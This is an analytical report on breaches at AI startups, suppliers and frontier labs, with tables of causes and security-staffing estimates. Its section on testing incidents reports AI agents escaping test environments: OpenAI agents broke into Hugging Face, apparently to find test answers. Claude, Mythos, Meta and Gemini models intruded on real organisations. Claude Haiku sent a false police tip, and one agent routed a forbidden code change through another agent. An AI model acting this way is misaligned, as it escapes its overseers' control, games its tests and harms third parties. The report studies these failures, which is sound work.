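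Some of this came from the second intrusion, which happened after the first notice appeared. But Claims Journal reports that the investigation of the early October breach also found wider losses, so the first notice understated what had already happened. The understatement need not have been dishonest. Three days into an investigation, "no evidence" may mean that investigators have checked and found nothing, that they have barely started, or that the logs don't exist. Fireworks later strengthened its logging, which suggests there was room for improvement. Customers should treat the losses listed in such a notice as a minimum.

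Fireworks still maintains the part of its original statement that said it had found no impact on its inference service or two of its other products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). This is the company's own finding.

### What remains unknown

Fireworks hasn't said how the intruder first got the company's internal credentials. This is the largest gap, because a stolen laptop session, a leaked key and a bribed employee would involve quite different weaknesses.

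Uber, Cursor and Notion all trace their incidents to Fireworks, but as David points out, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them. The timing of the Uber theft closely fits the October 6 credentials. Cursor hasn't published the date the intruder copied its traces, and Notion hasn't said which intrusion exposed its transcripts.

More than one group may have been involved. Fireworks blames a criminal group that resells AI access. Claims Journal reports that the company tied this group to the early October incident and gave no information about who was behind the later one. Planting a back door on thousands of programmers' computers is an odd way to get AI access for resale, though such computers do hold many keys. One thief could also have sold the keys to another. I would not put much weight on any account that blames a single culprit until investigators publish more.

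### Nine further incidents

The table below covers incidents from 2025 and 2026 at companies, other than frontier labs, that build AI products or supply the tools and hosting behind them. Each incident has enough public detail to fill at least two of the five columns after the name. Incidents that may belong to the same campaign either share a row or are represented by one of them. For example, the table includes Northflank but not WorkOS or Trigger.dev, which disclosed hacks within days of it. The cases are mostly well documented, and large and embarrassing ones are probably over-represented.

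| Incident | Entry point | Failed control | Who discovered it | Time to discovery | What was reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradox.ai, hiring chatbot (June 2025) | Test account with the password 123456 | Default password; no check on whose records a user could open | Researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry | Perhaps six years; account unused since 2019 | Up to 64 million job application records |
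| Base44, AI app builder (July 2025) | Open registration with an app's public ID | No check that a new user belonged to the app | Wiz | Not public | Private apps on the platform |
| Salesloft's Drift, AI sales chat (August 2025) | Salesloft's GitHub account, then stolen Drift tokens | Long-lived tokens to customers' systems | Salesloft | About five months | Sales and support records of over 700 organisations |
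| Moltbook, social network for AI agents (January 2026) | Database key in the website's public code | No rules limiting who could read which rows | Wiz, among others | Days after launch | 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses |
| Lovable, AI app builder (early 2026) | Ordinary user account | A permissions change reopened old access | Outside researchers | Weeks | Chats on other users' public projects |
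| LiteLLM, gateway software (March 2026) | Poisoned security scanner in its build process | Publishing token within the scanner's reach | A user whose computer crashed | Hours | Credentials on machines that installed it; Mercor among the victims |
| Vercel, through Context.ai (April 2026) | Password-stealing malware at Context.ai | Broad access for an outside tool | Not public | About two months | Some internal systems |
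| Hugging Face and a Modal customer (July 2026) | OpenAI's escaped test agents | No login on the Modal customer's endpoint; unclear at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, for its part | Two weeks at most | Internal datasets and service credentials |
| Northflank, application hosting (October 2026) | Not in its timeline | Unclear; the alert worked | Northflank | Unknown before the alert | Possibly all environment variables |

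The breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, apparently began at another company, Context.ai, which made an AI productivity tool. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), drawing on the security company Trend Micro, reports that a Context.ai employee had apparently downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox. The scripts contained malware that stole credentials, which the intruder used to get into Context.ai's cloud account. That account held tokens giving access to users' Google accounts, including one belonging to a Vercel employee. The intruder used that employee's account to reach Vercel's internal systems. Vercel blamed a "small, third-party AI tool", according to iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation*.

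Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking. On the way they used exposed login credentials for four accounts and an endpoint that a customer of the computing company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

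### Counting the causes

Adding the Fireworks chain makes ten incidents. Most have more than one cause, so the counts below add up to more than ten.

| Cause | Incidents | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or over-broad credentials | 5 | Fireworks, Drift, LiteLLM, Vercel, OpenAI's agents |
| Missing access checks | 5 | Paradox.ai, Base44, Moltbook, Lovable, the Modal customer |
| Compromised supplier or package | 4 | Fireworks, Drift, LiteLLM, Vercel |
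| Secrets stored among data | 3 | Fireworks, Drift, Moltbook |
| Alerts that did not fire | 1 | Uber, in the Fireworks chain |

All four supplier breaches also involved credentials. A compromised supplier is dangerous mainly because it holds keys to its customers' systems, so a customer faces much less risk if its keys grant limited access and expire quickly.

Outside researchers found four of the five missing access checks, partly because they can lawfully notice that a website returns other people's records but can't lawfully test which stolen passwords still work. The split between credentials and access checks therefore reflects what researchers are able to look for as much as how AI companies fail.

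Cases where security alerts failed to fire are almost certainly undercounted, because few companies volunteer that information. Uber admitted that its alerts never fired. Intruders had access for months at Salesloft and Context.ai, which suggests that monitoring missed something there too.

Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of thousands of breaches across all industries, provides a base rate to compare with this mix. It found that, excluding employees' errors and misuse, 22% of breaches began with credential abuse, 20% with exploited software vulnerabilities and 16% with phishing. A third party was involved in 30% of breaches, double the previous year's share.

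Verizon counts only confirmed breaches, so a fair comparison excludes Paradox.ai, Base44, Moltbook and Lovable, where researchers found an exposure. Four of the remaining six incidents involved a compromised supplier or package. If the true share were Verizon's 30%, a random sample of six breaches would include at least four of that kind about 7% of the time. But these six aren't a random sample, and supplier breaches get more coverage because they have more victims. Verizon's figures also predate all ten incidents, and the share, which had doubled in one year, may well have risen since. AI companies' dependence on suppliers may be more dangerous than other firms', but these six cases can't establish that.

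Credentials played a part in five of the six breaches in the table. That share isn't directly comparable with Verizon's 22%, which covers only breaches where credentials were the first way in. The table includes credentials used at any stage, and nearly every intruder who gets far obtains a password at some point.

None of these ten incidents is known to have started with unpatched software, although Black Kite flagged critical unpatched vulnerabilities at about a third of the AI suppliers it scanned. How the attack began is still unclear in several cases, so this could change. For now, the documented failures suggest that an AI company trying to prevent a breach should check that its keys are secure before it checks for missing patches.

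The breaches had ordinary causes, but the stolen material is less familiar. Agent traces and chat transcripts accumulate secrets that people never meant to store, and a thief can make money from a stolen AI key the same day.

### Why thieves want AI accounts

In their November 2026 warning about LLMjacking, Google and Mandiant also described how the trade is organised (Markovic, 2026, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*). One group breaks into companies and collects keys. Another pools the stolen access and sells it to subscribers, much as a pirate television service resells channels.

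One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and the researchers believe Jet Night can profit at its price only by using stolen keys. A thief supplying it made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million.

That works out at about $2 a call. To take in $1 million at $60 a month, Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 months of subscription, so the victim probably loses far more than the criminals gain. The criminals can still profit, even from a key that lasts only a few hours, because someone else pays for the computing. Jet Night has told its subscribers about several outages, which probably happened because victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys. It presumably then needed new ones.

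One group of thieves collected keys from public GitHub repositories, a kind of leak that Wiz found at most of the AI companies it scanned, and first tested them with requests kept too small to set off an alert. More often, thieves got in with a stolen cloud credential.

Companies that hold many customers' keys are especially attractive targets. Brandefense, a security vendor, explains that a LiteLLM gateway is a good target because it passes a company's requests to whichever model provider it chooses, so it may hold keys for all of them. An intruder who can run code on the gateway gets every key it holds without breaking into anything else. CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) reports similar concerns about the model keys and agent credentials that AI components can access.

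After an intrusion in 2026, Braintrust, which helps companies test their AI products, told every customer with stored AI provider keys to replace them. According to SecurityWeek, at least one customer had been affected and three more reported suspicious spikes in AI usage. The spikes are consistent with someone reselling the access, but the company was still investigating.

This evidence partly supports the view that AI companies are breached because they are heavily attacked, since stolen keys to leading models have a ready market and a known price. But Mandiant's cases came from finance, retail, technology and transport, so any company that buys AI in bulk now faces this threat. The resale market explains why thieves look for keys, but not why Cursor's keys were in old agent traces.

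### Whether AI-written code is to blame

A popular explanation is that these companies let AI write their software and didn't check it. Moltbook is the best example. Its founder said publicly that he hadn't written a line of its code, and the site launched without the basic database rules that keep one user from reading another's data. AI tools made it possible to publish a working social network without anyone involved knowing it needed those rules.

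The other nine incidents offer much less evidence that AI-written code was the cause. The Paradox.ai account had gone unused since 2019, before AI coding tools were in common use. At Drift, LiteLLM and Vercel, intruders used stolen tokens, which would have worked just as well against hand-written software. In the Fireworks chain, the documented failures are excessive privileges, slow warnings and passwords left in data. Base44 and Lovable both sell AI tools for building apps, so AI may well have written some of the faulty code on their own platforms, but there is no documentation of who or what wrote it. The causes at Northflank and Hugging Face are unclear. AI-written code is therefore a well-supported cause in one of the ten cases and a possible cause in a few more.

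The evidence is stronger for the apps that customers build with these tools. In 2025 the developer Matt Palmer and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found that 170, about 10%, let outsiders read data because of missing database rules. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, but anyone could repeat the test. In November 2026 Radar Digital reported research that found more than 35,000 apps created with Grok, xAI's model, accessible without a login. Some of their makers may have intended this, since many apps don't need one. Most of these apps belong to individuals and small businesses that will never appear on a list of AI company breaches, so such a list understates any harm AI-written code causes.

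AI-written code could also contribute indirectly by leaking keys. The OECD links AI-assisted code to a doubled rate of leaked secrets, which the resale gangs collect. None of the ten incidents has been traced to a key that an AI tool put in the wrong file, but the source of the first stolen credentials at Fireworks is still unknown.

Breach notices rarely mention whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. Even that information could mislead, because an AI that writes most of a company's code can also write most of its faulty code, even if it makes mistakes less often than people do. Blaming AI fairly would require comparing the rates of serious faults in AI-written and human-written code that does the same job.

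## Whether frontier labs differ from application startups

At least ten ordinary incidents at frontier labs have come to light since the start of 2023, coincidentally the same as the number of startup and supplier incidents already described. One would expect the labs to be better protected, because they have far more money than companies like Fireworks and Cursor and their secrets are worth more. In 2026 several labs also admitted that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Those cases need separate treatment because they concern containment rather than theft.

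### Ten ordinary incidents

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), the intruder copied details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where it builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They didn't tell the public because the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they didn't tell law enforcement because they thought the hacker had no link to a foreign government. The story came out 15 months later, when two people spoke to The New York Times, according to *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (Fox Business, 2024). OpenAI told Jackson that it had found and fixed the underlying problem, but how the intruder got in is still not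 public.

In March 2023, a bug in an open-source component let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI later said the bug might also have exposed the names, email addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Users noticed and posted about it, and OpenAI published an explanation four days later.

OpenAI's third case came through a supplier. Mixpanel, which analysed how people used the website for OpenAI's developer service, noticed on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had copied a dataset. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses, rough locations and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or keys. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI's own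 systems were not breached, as the company says, but it had chosen to let an analytics tool collect names and email addresses.

In January 2025, as its chatbot was making it world-famous, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had a database that anyone could open without a password. Wiz found it within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public systems. The database held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch.

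In May 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private models, some of them apparently built for SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked secrets, had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. When GitGuardian then wrote to xAI's security staff, they told it to file a report through xAI's bug bounty programme.

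Anthropic made two publishing mistakes within a week in March 2026. Fortune found that the company's content management system had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. Five days later Anthropic released a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code. Outsiders found both mistakes, and the company blamed human error each time.

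### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected companies because of how well it could hack. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment (Jungco, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026).

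Anthropic's August risk report describes a very similar case, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the model within 90 minutes of learning of the problem.

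These are probably the same event. The accounts match on the month, the model, the route through vendors and the length of access, since Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and Bloomberg published exactly two weeks later. But they differ on who was involved. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* describes outsiders exploiting shared accounts and keys at vendors that do penetration testing (attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses), which is quite different from labelling data. Reporters may have got the vendor wrong, or the contractors may have passed the access on to friends in a forum. If there were two events, Anthropic lost control of its most restricted model through its vendors twice in one month, but the comparison below counts them as one.

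### What a large parent company changes

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams work inside companies with large, long-established security departments. After Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, the company rebuilt its internal network so that being on the office network no longer gives anyone special access. A lab inside such a company gets login systems, monitoring and an incident team on its first day, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to build theirs while they grew.

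Neither parent company has a clean record on AI security. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. The files were mostly about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. He began copying the files in May 2022, and Google found the main uploads only at the end of 2023, so even a very strong security department took about a year and a half to notice an insider.

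Meta's AI assistant was missing an access check, the same fault that researchers found at Lovable and Base44. In December 2024 the researcher Sandeep Hodkasia told Meta that users could read other people's prompts and answers by changing a number in a request. Meta paid a reward and fixed the fault in January 2025, and the public heard about it that July.

The record is also harder to interpret when a lab belongs to a large company. In August 2025 Google disclosed that criminals had copied contact details of small businesses from one of its sales databases. A list of breaches at companies that own frontier labs would include this incident, though it is little evidence about DeepMind's security. No breach of DeepMind's own research systems has become public, and one that did might be reported as a Google breach, with no mention of the lab.

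### When models under test reached real systems

Labs test how well a model can hack by giving it a practice target and switching off the safeguards that customers' versions have. This is safe only if the model can't reach real systems, or if someone stops it quickly when it does. In 2026 these precautions failed at four labs.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 9 July, after OpenAI had missed several warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own technical report, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in about late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the agents but decided the test could continue. By comparison, Northflank's engineers had a first patch in place 19 minutes after their alert. OpenAI's monitoring worked better than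 Uber's, whose alerts never fired, but it didn't prevent the breach because the staff who read the alert misjudged it.

OpenAI (2026) says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apparently didn't know its agents had hacked anyone outside until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The accounts can both be true if OpenAI's staff noticed the activity on their own network without realising it had spread beyond it.

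OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic found all three cases within a day of starting to look, which suggests it could have found them months earlier. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

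Anthropic's first account of those three cases, like the first notice from Fireworks, understated the problem. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether they were the only ones. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed because it left out a set of transcripts. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the cases closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, and had accepted the models' stated belief that everything was a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real.

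The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had its own incident while testing Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, so the isolation worked as designed, and the mistake was in the institute's design rather than the lab's.

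Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems and changed them. It is unclear whether Meta came forward unprompted. A letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, but Fortune (2026) reports that the news site The Information broke the story a day later and that Meta then confirmed it. Google knew in July about three intrusions by its Gemini models but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to Willison (2026). Google reasoned that the models had done no harm and had stopped once they recognised a real company.

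A large share of these cases involve one vendor, the security testing company Irregular. The evidence supports a link to two labs, Anthropic and Meta, although Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, also names OpenAI. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in environments that Irregular built, and according to The News, Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI says the Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test on its own infrastructure. The five cases at Anthropic and Meta may therefore stem from one vendor's repeated setup error, much as the breaches at Uber, Cursor and Notion all stem from Fireworks. They are weak evidence that labs in general can't isolate a model, and better evidence that neither lab independently checked its vendor's setup.

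Anthropic was also late to report a minor case. On 18 July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working through practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in the week of its public report in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable", though the gap was closer to three months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact. That seems fair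 for a tip that nobody read, but luck and a spam filter limited the harm, rather than Anthropic's monitoring.

### Comparing the two groups

The table leaves out the testing cases, because the startups have nothing similar. An incident can have more than one cause.

| | Ten lab incidents | Ten startup and supplier incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Missing access checks or open storage 3, credentials 2, suppliers 2; also a software fault, a packaging error, an insider and one unknown | Credentials 5, missing access checks 5, suppliers 4 |
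| Most sensitive material reached | AI design details, chip and data-centre files, chat logs, use of restricted models | Driving licences, job applications, customers' keys and files |
| Who discovered it | Outsiders 7, the lab 2, its supplier 1 | Outsiders 5, the company 4, unknown 1 |
| From the company's knowledge to the public's | Hours to 15 months | Mostly days to weeks, where known |

The causes of incidents at labs and startups overlap heavily. Six of the ten lab incidents involved a missing check, a poorly secured credential or a supplier, the same three causes that are most common on the startup list. DeepSeek stored secret keys among its chat logs, as Cursor did in its agent traces. The labs stand out most for how often they published something by accident, which an attacker needs no skill to benefit from.

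Breaches at the startups have so far done more measurable harm to ordinary people than breaches at the labs. Paradox.ai exposed millions of job application records, and Uber lost drivers' licence details through Fireworks. None of the ten lab incidents is known to have caused harm on that scale, although DeepSeek's open database might have if an attacker had found it before Wiz did. The labs mostly lost their own designs, drafts and source code, as well as control over who used a model.

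Outsiders discovered more of the labs' incidents than of the startups' because more of the labs' incidents were exposures rather than breaches. Outsiders found all of the exposures, six at labs and four at startups. The labs found two of their four breaches themselves and the startups found four of their six, but these numbers are too small to show a difference between the two groups.

Exposures make up a larger share of incidents at frontier labs than at application startups. Perhaps labs are better at keeping intruders out, so most of their remaining incidents come from careless publishing. But the extra scrutiny that famous labs get would produce the same pattern.

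The labs' incidents also went undisclosed the longest, at 15 months for the breach of OpenAI's forum and about seven months for Meta's access fault. These delays show that a lab will stay silent when the law lets it. But the forum breach became public only because people inside OpenAI talked to a newspaper, and a small startup that kept quiet about a similar breach would probably never appear on a list like this one. The comparison therefore can't show that startups are more open.

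When labs do publish, they sometimes disclose much more than startups do. OpenAI described warnings it had missed. Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the case that worried it most, and gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff. Fireworks has published nothing as thorough.

### Why comparing rates fails

Six labs had ten incidents over about 23 firm-years, counting from the start of 2023 or from a lab's founding if later. That is 0.43 incidents per firm per year. If incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, the 95% range around that estimate is about 0.2 to 0.8. OpenAI and Anthropic account for six of the ten incidents, so the rate largely describes those two companies. Including the testing cases would add at least another ten incidents and roughly double the rate, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as an incident.

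The startup rate is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many firm-years the ten cases came from. Black Kite scanned 18,160 AI suppliers. If these suppliers had publicly recorded incidents at the labs' rate, there would be nearly 8,000 a year, far more than the actual number of public cases. The labs' recorded rate is therefore many times higher, but this is not good evidence that their security is many times worse, because each lab is far bigger than a typical supplier and far more closely watched.

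Comparing labs with equally famous, equally fast-growing companies that also have thousands of staff would help in principle, but hardly any exist outside AI. Waiting for more data won't help quickly either, since six labs add only six firm-years each year.

### The argument that labs are better protected

One argument that the labs do better is that intruders didn't get far. The person who read OpenAI's forum didn't reach the systems that hold its models. Mixpanel had only analytics data. According to The Next Web's summary of the risk report, nobody in the Mythos case took model weights, reached customer data or got into Anthropic's core networks. Incidents at a company with good internal barriers should be like these, embarrassing but limited. At Fireworks, by contrast, one set of internal credentials gave access to several customers' secrets.

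No leading closed lab has publicly confirmed the theft of its model weights. The known leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. A year later the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models.

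There is also some evidence of serious effort by frontier labs. In April 2026 Anthropic made hardening its systems a company-wide priority that could override other work, including research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the results, including fewer accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default. Few startups could do this. The list also implies that before April some clusters allowed outgoing traffic by default, even though the company was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

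The absence of confirmed weight theft is only weak evidence that such theft is rare. The record covers about 15 firm-years across the four labs that have kept their best weights closed since 2023 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI). By the rule of three, even if every theft came to light, a clean record would be compatible with a rate as high as one theft per lab every five years. If only a fifth of thefts came to light, it would be compatible with a rate as high as one per lab every year. The true rate is probably much lower because copying a frontier model's weights means moving a very large amount of data, but the clean record adds little support for that conclusion.

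### The argument that labs make the same mistakes with more at stake

Between them, four of the six labs made beginners' errors: an open database, a key on GitHub, a missing permission check and a public folder of drafts. Money evidently didn't prevent this. Anthropic admits that its hardening effort overlooked its model tests, especially those that vendors ran, and that those tests largely relied on a single layer of defence.

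The testing cases also weaken the claim that security incidents stay outside the labs' core systems. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets while moving through its network and gained administrator access to part of its cloud. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents started inside the network and were unusually good at hacking, so this doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same. But a capable intruder could have reached the same systems after getting into the research environment, perhaps through a stolen laptop session. OpenAI's earlier incidents didn't reveal how weak its barriers were, since nobody is known to have tried to get past them in those incidents.

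Anthropic had a comparable gap in its monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the filters against biological weapons misuse and the logging of flagged conversations for about 50,000 outside contractors, The Next Web reports. Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it wouldn't have known about any misuse while the logging was off. It concluded that other such gaps probably exist.

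The evidence for this second position is stronger, at least for day-to-day mistakes. Where the two groups can be compared at all, the labs fail in the same ways as the startups and rely about as much on outsiders to tell them about the failures. The first position rests mostly on thefts that nobody has reported. The labs may well guard their weights much more carefully than their websites, but the public record offers very little evidence about this because it consists largely of website mistakes, supplier breaches and tests.

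The difference in stakes is clearer. Uber's drivers can get new licence numbers and Cursor could cancel its keys, but a lab can't cancel weights that have been copied. Labs therefore need to be more careful than a good startup.

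## Security staff measured against headcount and valuation

If fast growth explains AI companies' incidents, these companies should have fewer security staff than slower-growing firms of the same size. Few of them publish a count. Outsiders can piece together a rough history of Anthropic's security staffing from its documents and a former employee's recollections, but they have to guess for most of the other companies.

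Two ratios are useful:

security staff per 100 employees = 100 × security staff ÷ all employees

value per security employee = company valuation ÷ security staff

A firm with 400 employees, 20 of them in security, and a valuation of $10 billion has 5 security staff per 100 employees and $500 million of value per security employee. The first ratio is the share of the workforce that works in security, and the second is a crude measure of how much each of those people has to protect.

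### Who counts as security staff

Companies differ in which jobs they place in the security department. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's first security chief, oversaw IT and physical security as well as the engineers who defend its systems, according to his Databricks speaker biography, *Jason Clinton*. A headcount of such a department would include IT staff who set up laptops.

AI safety researchers study whether a model might behave dangerously, whereas security staff keep intruders out of the company's systems. Press headcounts often cover the safety researchers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but that doesn't show how many people guard the labs' networks. The two jobs overlap when a lab has to contain a model that can hack.

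Even a careful count of security staff misses a lot of protective work, because outside firms and cloud hosts do some of it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to attack its defences alongside its own teams. A company that rents computers from Amazon or Google also benefits from their guards and hardware specialists. Neither kind of help is always reliable, as Anthropic found with Irregular's test environments and Fireworks found with its cloud provider.

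Engineers outside the security department do security work too. In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto its security infrastructure, according to one person interviewed for AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Such a move might not change the security department's headcount, even though the amount of security work would rise sharply.

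AI agents complicate comparisons of security staff with total headcount more than anything else does. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude now produces about 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the number of security staff per engineer had stayed the same, each security employee would have eight times as much new code to cover. Anthropic has responded by having agents review the code. One early tool, which checks the designs of new projects for weaknesses, saved most of the application security team's time. The share of code changes that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

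Clinton also estimates that the new automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai. The figure is useful partly because it is modest. Anthropic sells the tools he describes, and someone still has to supervise them. After a model upgrade, for example, an incident response agent that wasn't allowed to change code asked another agent to do it, and a human reviewer stopped the change.

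A company may have fewer security staff per 100 employees because it has neglected security or because it has automated routine security work. In *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, Clinton (2025) said Anthropic needed fewer junior staff than before, in security as well as other departments. The Information reported in August 2025 that a large IT company had cut half of its incident response team after automating "grunt work". Outsiders can't tell from the ratio alone whether such a cut was wise.

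### Anthropic, from two part-timers to several hundred

In 2022 Anthropic's security team had two part-time members, Ben Mann and Jeffrey Ladish. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalls it as a nervous time. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. If each man spent half his time on security, Anthropic had the equivalent of about one full-time security employee, or 1.2 per 100 employees.

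Clinton arrived from Google in April 2023, about two years after the company was founded. In a talk in February 2024 Ladish put the team at "a few dozen" and said it was due to double soon. He had left Anthropic in 2022, so this was an outsider's understanding, though a well-informed one. Pasricha gives a headcount of 300, apparently for late 2023. If hiring continued at a similar pace, the company had perhaps 300 to 400 employees when Ladish spoke. Taking "a few dozen" as 24 to 48 people gives:

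lowest: 24 ÷ 400 = 6 per 100

highest: 48 ÷ 300 = 16 per 100

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published three months later, reports that around 8% of employees were working on "security-adjacent areas", which falls inside this range. The phrase is vague and probably covers more people than the security team, so the team's true share may have been nearer 6% than 16%.

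Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If the planned doubling had happened by then, the security team had 48 to 96 people, or about 5–10% of employees. In its May 2025 policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly the same share of employees to work on security and related areas.

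That range is an expectation, not a count, and Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy. The standard was meant to stop most criminals and corporate spies, but it explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. Ladish guessed that protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Even if Anthropic has 10 security staff per 100 employees, that may be enough to stop most criminals but far too few to stop those states.

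No public document gives the number of security staff for 2026. Applying the 5–10% range to September's 5,300 employees gives 265 to 530 people. The table summarizes the history. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024 and, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), at $61.5 billion in March 2025.

| Date | Employees | Security staff | Per 100 employees | Valuation | Value per security employee |
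|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 85 | Two part-time | About 1 | Not used | Not calculated |
| February 2024 | 300–400 (estimate) | 24–48 | 6–16 | $18 billion | $0.4–0.8 billion |
| Early 2025 | 940 | 48–96, if the team doubled | 5–10 | $61.5 billion | $0.6–1.3 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | 5,300 | 265–530, if 5–10% still holds | 5–10 (assumed) | $1.5 trillion | $2.8–5.7 billion |

On these assumptions, the value per security employee has risen at least threefold since February 2024, and probably more. This rise is easy to overinterpret. To hold the ratio at its early 2025 level, Anthropic would now need between 22% and 44% of its employees in security, which hardly any company outside the security business would consider. The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to protection. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion after its market debut, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic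 tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). That was a third more value per security employee than at the offer price, although there was nothing new to steal.

The growth of the security team is more worrying than either ratio. If the share of security staff stayed constant while the company grew from 940 people to 5,300, at least 82% of the team joined within those 21 months. Even if the share halved from 10% to 5%, at least 64% would be new. Some of the newcomers are very experienced. Anthropic hired its new security chief, Vitaly Gudanets, from Netflix, and Clinton stayed on as deputy, according to The Stack. But even experienced newcomers have to learn which old accounts exist and who set them up.

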